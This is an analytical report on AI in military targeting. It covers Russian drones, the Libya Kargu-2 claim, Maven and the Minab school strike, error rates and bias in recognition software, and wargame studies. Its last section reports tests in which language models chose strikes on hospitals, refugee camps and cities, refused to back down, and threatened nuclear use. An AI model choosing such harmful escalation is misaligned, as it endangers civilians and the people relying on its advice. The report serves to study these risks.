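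Most of this evidence would also fit a simpler weapon. A drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna and sends no signal, and it may carry a camera and a computer only to navigate. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026, points out that American cruise missiles were already comparing the ground below them with stored images in the 1980s. The code is therefore the crucial evidence, and the public account of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Nvidia confirmed only that the modules in the reporters' photographs were its product. Those photographs show two other drones, and the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The Ukrainian explanation is still the most likely, because the investigators had the hardware and described in some detail what was on it.

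If they are right, the three people died because Russian operators chose a petrol station as the target and the drone flew into a wall on the way, not because software mistook them for soldiers. A pilot watching the video might have steered round the wall or noticed a young woman running. The pilot might also have carried on, since local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these test flights at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres.

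Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new drones might escape conventional drone detectors. Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May. In August its military intelligence service announced that it had found the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Molfar traces patents on automatic recognition of military equipment to a researcher at a Moscow institute, and dates a Russian drone maker's talks about a guidance system to 2023. Molfar argues that Russia is deliberately moving towards full autonomy, and that a 25% error rate would matter little to an army launching cheap drones in large numbers.

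Patents and business talks show what Russian engineers are working on, and a module in a missile shows roughly how much computing the missile can do, but neither proves that the missile has ever chosen a target. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage and good reason to stress the danger. This evidence mostly concerns drones and missiles. Much less is public about any software that Russian headquarters use to sort and rank targets, so a fair comparison with Delta is not possible.

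### The Libya claim

New Scientist presented Kokhanovskyy's account as the first time that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers. In May 2021 it had reported that drones in Libya might have been the first to attack people autonomously. That story was based on a few sentences about fighting in March 2020, in a 2021 report to the Security Council by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target, and described it as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator.

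The panel attributed no particular death to the Kargu-2, although many later articles treated its report as proof that a robot had killed someone on its own initiative. It mentioned the Kargu-2 together with larger remotely piloted aircraft and other munitions, without separating what each had done, and its description of the drone's programming concerned what the weapon could do. An operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, and the head of STM, which makes it, said in 2021 that it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the wreckage shows only that the drone was in Libya, and an attack under an operator's control would have left the same wreckage.

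Investigators would need the drone's stored data, a recording of radio traffic during the attack, or testimony from the people who launched it. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous attacks may leave behind no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The physical evidence is much stronger in the Zaporizhzhia case than in the Libyan one, because investigators recovered modules they could read. Kokhanovskyy, by contrast, says plainly that the drones chose their own targets, but nobody has produced a drone, a log or a second witness to support his account.

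### NATO, Britain and other forces

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025. It said the purchase had taken only six months from the first statement of requirements, and that the software would go to Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations. NATO members still have their own legal duties and limits on the use of force, so officers from two countries could see the same target in the software and have different authority to approve a strike on it.

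Britain is building its own network, the Digital Targeting Web. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised it by 2027, with more than £1 billion of funding, so that a sensor in one service could pass a target to a weapon in another. In the government's example, a ship or satellite detects a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. Project Asgard, the British Army's early contribution, combines drones, AI software and long-range weapons, and soldiers tried it out in Estonia in May 2025. British policy requires human involvement in targeting decisions. An exercise can show that the connections work and how fast a target moves along them, but the one in Estonia involved no wartime enemy passing off decoys as command posts and no civilians living next to a command post.

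Evidence from other recent wars is weaker. A senior Indian Army officer said in October 2025 that AI tools had helped combine intelligence and identify targets during the four days of fighting with Pakistan that May, and Indian newspapers reported 94% accuracy. Like Ukraine's 70%, that figure means little unless we know what the army counted. In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have used drones heavily, including against towns. Such attacks need only a pilot or a set of coordinates, and there is no well-sourced case of AI selecting the targets.

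### Front lines and cities

Ukraine's front is about as favourable a place for recognition software as a real war offers. Kramer describes a zone, wider than the 18-mile range of standard artillery shells, where either army can use exploding drones to kill anyone it sees. Most civilians who could leave such places have left, so a large object moving along a track there is quite likely to be military, and tanks look different from farm vehicles.

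The same software would produce very different results in a city, even if it worked equally well there. Suppose a hypothetical program marks 70% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 1% of civilian ones. On a stretch of front with 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, it would make 71 marks, one of them wrong. In a city with 10 military and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it would make 107 marks, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who accepted every mark would approve an attack on one civilian vehicle at the front and on 100 in the city. Ukraine's 70% figure would therefore be a poor guide to how Avengers might perform over a town, even if the ministry published the missing false-positive rate for the front.

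The front is also more complicated than in the example. Soldiers there drive pickups and ride motorcycles, and some villagers have stayed. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but a camera may have trouble telling them from soldiers who are attacking, and a drone that attacks everything it sees would kill them too.

Some experts expect AI to make weapons safer, and would even require it. Kramer reports their argument that a weapon that can check its target before it strikes, however imperfectly, is better than a shell or unguided bomb that hits whatever is there. This is persuasive for a drone hunting howitzers in open country, where the realistic alternative may be firing fifty shells into the same treeline. The argument is weaker in a city, where air forces mostly attack buildings. Software can recognise an apartment block, but the image does not show whether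 a militia commander is on the third floor or who lives on the second. Analysts have to work that out from intercepts, informants and records that may be out of date.

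## Speed, old data and the Minab school strike

An out-of-date record of this kind appears to have led to the deaths of more than 150 people, most of them children, on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war with Iran. A US missile destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A US target database still listed the building as military, although it had become a school years earlier. Many people quickly blamed AI. Others have blamed the pace of the campaign or neglect of the database.

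### The pace of the campaign

The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with help from Maven, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The total reached 5,500 by 11 March. On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 over 38 days. Klare notes that this count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The totals imply that the pace dropped after the first day, to roughly 410 targets a day until 11 March and 290 a day after that. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks recent conflicts, found that the campaign covered more sites in its opening days than recent US or Israeli campaigns did in theirs, including the one in Gaza.

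It is unclear what the military counts as one target. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the Minab school and 12 other structures in the compound next to it. The military could have recorded these as 13 targets or as one, so the daily figures are only a rough guide to how many separate judgements staff had to make.

Admiral Cooper, the US commander, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His claim is hard to dispute when the target is a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel. The launcher may fire within minutes, and if the decision is slow, its missile could kill people living where it lands.

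Planned strikes on fixed sites, such as factories and naval bases, seldom need a fast review, even when the attack itself must be fast. A commander may want to hit many of these sites in the first hours of a war, before ships leave port and officers leave their headquarters. But staff can check the sites in the weeks before, and again the night before, without giving the enemy any extra time to react.

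Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Later events in the war give this some support. In July, according to Axios's sources, Cooper told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran. If so, processing targets faster could have done little for the campaign by then. Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in November.

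### Minutes per target

Real staffing is secret, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a headquarters uses shifts to keep 20 reviewers at their desks throughout the first 24 hours. That gives 480 hours of review time, or 28.8 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If two reviewers must check every target, each has 14.4 minutes. Meetings, meals and arguments over difficult cases would reduce that time.

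Half an hour may be enough for some checks. In a few minutes, an analyst could compare a recent satellite image of a naval base with the image on file and notice a new sports field. Half an hour is much less useful if the analyst has to find out who wrote a seven-year-old label, wait for a reply from another agency or ask for a new image.

The example is also too harsh in one respect, because staff prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand. The administration spent weeks planning the war, according to a July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). If 20 reviewers at the same headquarters had worked 12 hours a day for three weeks, they would have had 5,040 hours. That is about five hours for each of the first 1,000 targets, or 55 minutes for each of the 5,500 that the campaign had hit by 11 March.

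Even careful reviewers will approve some bad targets, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of strikes. If 1% of approved targets are wrong, 1,000 targets mean ten wrong strikes, and 13,000 mean 130. With the same error rate, a slower campaign that took two weeks to carry out 1,000 strikes might give staff time to discover the first mistake, look for its cause and prevent some of the other nine. When all 1,000 take place within a day, the ten mistakes have probably happened before anyone has investigated one.

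### From naval base to school

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's paramilitary Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building had disappeared, and it had gained three public entrances. The school had play areas, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. People briefed on the US inquiry could not establish exactly when it opened.

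The Associated Press reports that the school was one of more than 30 schools with the same name, set up for families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils had parents who worked on the base next door, and others were local children from the Baluch minority. AP found that both girls and boys attended, in separate rooms, although several accounts call it a girls' school.

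None of these changes reached the entry that US planners used. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, passed the building to Central Command with a code marking it as a military target. Officers there used the agency's old data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. They were supposed to check the information they received. Intelligence officers are also expected to update old data from the agency with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite images.

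Historically, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused more on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. President Donald Trump then made the navy a top target of the war, which may help explain why such an old entry mattered. Analysts have most reason to maintain entries for sites their superiors ask about, so a campaign that suddenly needs hundreds more targets is likely to draw on entries that nobody has properly checked for years.

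According to press reports that the senators summarise, one analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Published accounts do not explain whether those reviewers missed the school, or saw it and also recorded it in the wrong place. A US official told AP that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

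A separate safeguard should have caught the mistake. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as hospitals, mosques and schools. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon office that helped update them, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped the updates.

In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The senators cite reporting that the warnings appeared in the targeting system and that officers ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear whether the system was Maven, or whether any warning concerned the school in particular.

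### The morning of the strike

The attack came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9.40 a.m., and the school's staff started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that all schools would close. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike on the school at about 10.45. One father had collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

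A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Early reports did not rule out that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, but NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) already suggested a precision strike on the whole complex, possibly based on outdated targeting information.

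In September a fact-finding mission commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US State Department said it gave the mission's findings no credibility. But this finding fits the leaked US account, in which officers drew up coordinates for a building they believed was military. A more accurate missile would not have helped, since this one apparently hit the building its planners had targeted.

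Counts of the dead run from 156 to 182. Airwars spent months matching names from public sources and identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counted 156 dead and the UN mission 157, while Iranian state media settled on 168. Iranian officials also gave a figure of at least 175, which the senators repeated. The highest count is in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), which attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to state media. That is hard to reconcile with the other counts, and someone may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of children. The Airwars range is the best supported because it starts from named people. However, the explosions left many remains unrecognisable, and Iran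 had published no list of names when AP reconstructed the attack.

### What AI had to do with it

People suspected AI at once, partly because the strike came, as Lawfare notes, days after a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was running in Maven. Investigators looked into whether AI was at fault, but in March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake in wartime. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view.

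By October, people involved in the internal review were describing a larger role for software. They told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Guard facility and that Maven had then included it among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believed that a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

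These accounts are compatible. The officials in March explained where the error came from, and failing to correct a database is a human error. Bloomberg's sources explained how the error in the database led to a missile strike. A program may be working as its designers intended when it finds an entry for a Guard naval facility and recommends attacking it during a war against the Guard.

The evidence for over-reliance on Maven is still thin. The October sources had the benefit of a much longer inquiry, but they were anonymous, and "too much confidence" is a judgement about their colleagues' state of mind. Officers might have trusted the same label just as much on a printed list. To establish automation bias, investigators would have to show that staff checked the entry less carefully because Maven had recommended it. They could compare Maven's recommendations with targets from other sources,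 measuring how long officers spent on each or how often they opened the underlying images. Nobody has published such a comparison for the Iran campaign.

The US military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it relied on outdated maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The bombing killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were overstretched. Apart from the number of dead, the case closely resembles Minab, so it is hard to argue that the Minab strike could only have happened with Maven.

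#### What the software caused

No published evidence suggests that software created the false label. At Minab the building's identity came from a database, and no account of the inquiry describes a program mistaking an image of the school for a barracks. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but Ukrainian developers usually describe that danger as a machine misidentifying what is in its camera image.

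If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software helped put the school on the target list for the first day. Planners might well have included the building without the software, because it stood beside a real naval base that they wanted to destroy. But a slower staff might have produced a shorter list for that day and left out a minor naval site in the south. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems amplify existing failures, and did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind this strike. That seems about right, although how much AI amplified the failure is unknown.

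#### What the software failed to flag

The age of the entry and the analyst's note could have saved the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag old data and prompt staff to verify it, so using it was a preventable failure in how people set the system up. CNN's account suggests that a system did flag the data's age and that officers went ahead anyway. If so, better settings might have helped only by preventing officers from approving an old target until somebody rechecked it.

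It would help to know how many of the first day's targets carried the same warning. If 20 did, a couple of analysts could have rechecked them all in an afternoon, and ignoring the warnings would be very hard to excuse. If 800 did, the warning would have given officers little help in deciding which entries to check first, and many people would have learned to click past it.

The note was much more informative because it gave a specific reason to doubt the target. The planners apparently could not see it in their software because the analyst's tool and the targeting database were not connected. This was an ordinary data-sharing fault that could have been fixed without AI. The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times, that investigators regarded the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures, and that AI is supposed to close such gaps. A program could search old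 notes for words like "school", or compare the image on file with a recent one and flag the painted sports field for an analyst.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same mistakes happen faster. Maven's shared map should prevent planners from working with different copies of a target list, but it could make this problem worse when an entry is wrong, because everyone sees the same label and their agreement may look like confirmation.

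#### What haste caused

The speed of events is a poor explanation for the Minab error. The New York Times notes as background that officers sometimes fail to verify information in the opening days of a war because events move too quickly, but the missiles hit the school about an hour after the first bombs fell on Tehran. Planners had almost certainly chosen the building before the war started, when they were not under fire and the building had already been a school for years.

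Planners may still have been under pressure. A commander who wants 1,000 targets ready for the first day has a reason to dislike any warning that would remove some of them or send them back for another check. With 50 targets, the same commander could resolve every warning and lose very little. "Expediency" fits this pressure, though it is a secondhand description of the officers' thinking. The size of the list probably mattered more than the minutes available for each target, because checking a recent image would have taken so little time.

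Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, arguing that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed whether or not it included AI. This is a persuasive account of how the school got on the list. It is less helpful for deciding how to use Maven, because a flawed process is more dangerous when it produces 1,000 targets a day than when it produces 50.

### An unpublished investigation

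The military knew fairly early that it had probably hit the school. Within a week, staff completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, analysts normally study all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Sources told CNN that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out this stage and that it almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but that nobody had ordered it by early July.

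A US official said a separate inquiry, announced in March, was meant to replace the third stage. The official argued that the investigators had to come from outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. That is a good reason not to let the Defense Intelligence Agency determine who was at fault, since the false label came from that agency. But another of CNN's sources said the agency could have done its own review at the same time, and the result could have served as evidence.

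The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The command restricted what they had learned from interviews to a handful of officers, according to CNN's sources. Other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran at the time and might have used the information to avoid a similar mistake. The official attributed the delay to the need to examine the failures further, because they went back years and involved many layers.

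On 13 July, the 25 senators asked for the complete investigation, a version fit for publication and a plan to prevent a recurrence, all within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who did not sign the letter, also said that Congress had not received enough information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Trump, who had initially blamed Iran, said around the same time that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. By comparison, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

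In October Jason Crow, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked Hegseth to say by the 26th when the Pentagon would publish its report. Two days later, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

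At the start of December 2026, the investigation's findings were still unpublished, about eight months after they were submitted, and the administration had not directly accepted responsibility for the strike. Most of what outsiders know about the database, the warnings and Maven's role comes from anonymous officials. It is also unclear how many other database entries were as old as the school's, and whether anyone has checked them since.

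## Errors and bias in target recognition and language models

At Minab the false label apparently came from an old database entry. Recognition software can also produce false labels from fresh images. Even a good detector will do so often in places where nearly all the vehicles or people are civilian.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a program searches images of a city with 10,000 vehicles, of which 2% are military. It detects 90% of the military vehicles and misreads 5% of the civilian ones as military.

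| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program raises an alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Program raises no alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, about 27%, are correct. The program flags almost all of the military vehicles and only a small share of the civilian ones, but the city has 49 times as many civilian vehicles, so false alarms outnumber correct ones.

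Statisticians call the 2% the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of military vehicles that the program detects and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it misreads as military, then the share of alarms that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the earlier comparison, the hypothetical program raised mostly false alarms in the city because the base rate was lower there than at the front.

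A seller could truthfully call this program 94.9% accurate, because it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. That is close to the 94% accuracy that Indian newspapers reported after the fighting with Pakistan. A program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

Detecting more of the military vehicles would barely help, because even if the program found all 200, only 29% of its alarms would be correct. For 90% to be correct, its developers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles it mistakes for military ones from 5% to about 0.2%. They can usually get part of the way by raising the confidence score required for an alarm, but the program then misses more military vehicles. At a stricter setting, it might find 60% of the military vehicles and misidentify 0.5% of the civilian ones, producing 120 correct alarms and 49 false ones while missing 80 military vehicles.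 Whoever chooses the setting determines how many civilian vehicles are flagged for human review, and the officer who approves a strike may not know what the setting is.

Face recognition has the same problem on a larger scale. Wood and colleagues report that the US company Clearview AI, which offered its software to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media. They also report that the software's reliability remains unclear. If such a program wrongly matched one in every 100 million pairs of faces, searching that collection for one man would return about 20 strangers.

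### When errors add up and when they cancel out

Targeting software often passes the output of one program to another. If a process has four steps, each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four steps are right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴) and at least one is wrong in the other 19%. If the errors are not independent, the share of cases with all four steps right can range from 80%, when errors never fall on the same case, to 95%, when they always do.

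In July 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about a fictional army watching a town in enemy territory. One program scans satellite images for unusual activity and flags trucks at a disused community centre. The army starts tracking every phone that enters the site. One of the phones sends a text message in a regional dialect, which another program translates as containing the words "launching soon". This triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

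Software then matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and finds that his risk score is 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, the lowest score at which the system classifies someone as a member of the opposing army. The score draws on his social media posts, his contacts, six phone calls and three trips near an army base. Because the threat seems imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review all this, skips some of it and confirms the score. A drone's computer vision then labels four figures at the site as military-aged males from their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike.

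The story has at least six automated steps. If each were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all six would be right about 74% of the time. But here an early error makes later ones more likely. If "launching soon" is a mistranslation, it supplies false evidence and cuts the time for finding other mistakes to three minutes. The analyst also reads Christo's posts in machine translation, so a program that handles the dialect badly can mislead the analyst twice. Christo's score is exactly at the cut-off, so one misread post could have put him there.

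Airwars and AI Now invented the case to illustrate these dangers, so it can't show how often they occur. In Democracy Now!'s interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, gave a real example from an AP investigation. She said that a language model used by the Israeli military had misread an Arabic word for "payment" as something like "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the error. Khlaaf also said that such systems have a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60%. At 60% accuracy per step, four independent steps would all be right in only 13% of cases, but she didn't name a source, task or test for her figure, so it is weak evidence.

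Adding a system can also reduce error if it checks the same question instead of accepting the previous system's answer. Suppose the army in the vehicle example sends all 670 alarms to a second sensor with the same error rates and keeps only those that the second sensor also identifies as military. If the two sensors' errors are independent, 162 of the 180 correct alarms remain, but only about 25 of the 490 false ones do. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 27% to 87%, but the army now misses 38 military vehicles instead of 20. If both sensors checked every vehicle and the army accepted an alarm from either, it would find 198 of the 200 military vehicles but raise about 956 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

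Independence matters much more for this kind of check than for a chain. A thermal camera may reveal that a "tank" is a cold plywood decoy, because it measures heat, which an ordinary camera does not. Two programs trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistake when they analyse the same photograph. If the second repeats all 490 of the first one's errors, its agreement increases confidence in the results without catching any of those errors.

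The contacts, calls and trips near the base in Christo's file look like separate pieces of evidence, but they could all have one innocent cause, such as living near the base or running a café that soldiers use. An analyst who counts them as three confirmations may have only one fact, which is also true of most of Christo's neighbours.

### Where bias comes from

In practice, false alarms tend to fall on some people more than others. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* defines bias as a system's unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people or groups. This definition excludes a weapon designed to favour a particular type of enemy tank, although such a weapon is biased in a loose sense.

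Training images are one source of error, because a computer-vision model usually does worst on things that its labelled examples rarely show. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a program for recognising protected buildings whose developers treated Western architecture, such as its church styles, as typical of civilian buildings everywhere. They also warn that a tool trained on rural data may be inaccurate in a city. Snow, dust, low sun or a different camera angle can have a similar effect, because they can make the same truck look different from the training images.

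A model that suited a place at the start of a war may also become less accurate as the war changes that place. SIPRI calls this data drift and mentions two likely changes, a rise in the number of people with disabilities and new patterns of civilian movement. For example, a model might have learned to classify a line of vehicles driving at night without lights as military. If families later start fleeing this way, it could mistake them for a military convoy. Even sound tests done before the war may not show how well the model performs a year later.

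The enemy also tries to cause errors. An army that discovers that painted plywood decoys trigger a detector can build a hundred of them. It can also move fighters in delivery vans. If developers respond by adding those vans to the training data as military examples, the detector will find more of the fighters but also flag more civilian delivery vans. An error rate measured before the enemy adapted could then be far too low.

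#### Stand-ins for hostility

A tank is recognisable by its shape, but when fighters wear no uniform, a picture does not show who belongs to an armed group, so developers have to use indirect signs, or proxies, such as age, sex, contacts or movement. Militaries also used proxies before AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain location are lawful targets.

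*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes a system whose designers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily. An invented example shows how much harm this could do. In a town of 50,000 adults, 500 are fighters, 5,000 are migrant workers and 44,500 are other civilians. If 80% of the fighters, 80% of the migrant workers and 10% of the other civilians use prepaid cards, the system would flag 8,850 people, of whom 400, or 4.5%, are fighters. Migrant workers would make up 45% of the people flagged, although they are a tenth of the town's adults.

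A sensible army would not attack people because of a phone card alone, but would combine the card with other signs, as the risk score in Christo's story does. Several independent signs together can be far more informative than one. But migrant workers may also share crowded housing, travel at odd hours and call numbers abroad, so each added sign may count against the same people again.

Removing sensitive details from the data does not reliably prevent bias. A program with no record of ethnicity may still treat an ethnic group differently if its members live in one district, because it can find the pattern in their addresses. Past surveillance can also skew the data. An army that has watched one district closely for years will have found more fighters there, and a model trained on its records will direct more attention to that district. New arrests there may then seem to confirm the model,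 while the army learns little about the districts it never watched.

Bias can also cause systems to miss civilians. Bruun and Bo point out that a program trained on few images of wheelchair users may fail to detect them near a target. SIPRI gives the example of software that estimates civilian presence from phone activity and so overlooks people with little access to phones or the internet. These omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false alarms, which appear on the screen.

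SIPRI identifies ways in which bias can cause harm, but does not measure how often it does. Its evidence comes from published literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Outside the military, researchers have measured differences in performance between groups, for example in facial recognition systems that performed worse on darker skin. To find such a difference in a targeting program, a military would have to compare error rates across groups, because a reviewer who sees flagged people one at a time cannot tell that migrant workers make up nearly half the list.

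SIPRI recommends more representative data, testing for bias and stricter verification of targets, though it does not think developers can remove all bias. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that better data has a drawback, because a military that wants its software to recognise everyone in a town must first collect more information about them.

### Tests of language models

A detector's error rate is fairly simple to define, since a vehicle either is military or is not. A language model that proposes a plan is harder to score, because experts may disagree about the right answer. Researchers have therefore mostly tested these models in simulated crises and recorded the actions they select.

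In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict among six unnamed countries. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. On each turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on purely civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a commercial airport and a residential city. Five more were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power facilities. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

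Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian target in about 17% of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Llama 3.1 in 67%. A person who approved an attack on any of these targets would appear to violate the principle of distinction. The models' strikes also became more dangerous to civilians as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or mixed-use site, based on three historical attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

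The percentages make these choices look more common than they were, because each simulation gave the model up to 252 chances to make one. Llama 3.1, the worst of the three, averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4% of the maximum number of actions. Picking actions at random would have produced 42. The models therefore strongly tended to avoid civilian targets, but not reliably, and in a real war one attack on a refugee camp would be a catastrophe.

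The region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, but it sometimes affected how often models attacked mixed-use sites. Gemini 2.5 attacked these sites 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. Drinkall also notes that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that no human players took the same test. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released newer models since, so the rates describe older models. The finding that models differ considerably may last, and it makes choosing one for military planning partly a choice about risk to civilians.

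#### Wargames with newer models

Wargame studies from 2024 used even older models. Payne (2026) recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* that Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, while Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

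Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. A military that tested a model only on problems without deadlines could misjudge how it would behave in the first hours of a war. But 21 games among three models are a small sample, and a game with a winner may reward aggression more than a real crisis does.

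A much larger test followed in August 2026 from CSIS and Scale AI, which also builds planning software for the Pentagon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose to use the weapons less than 2% of the time.

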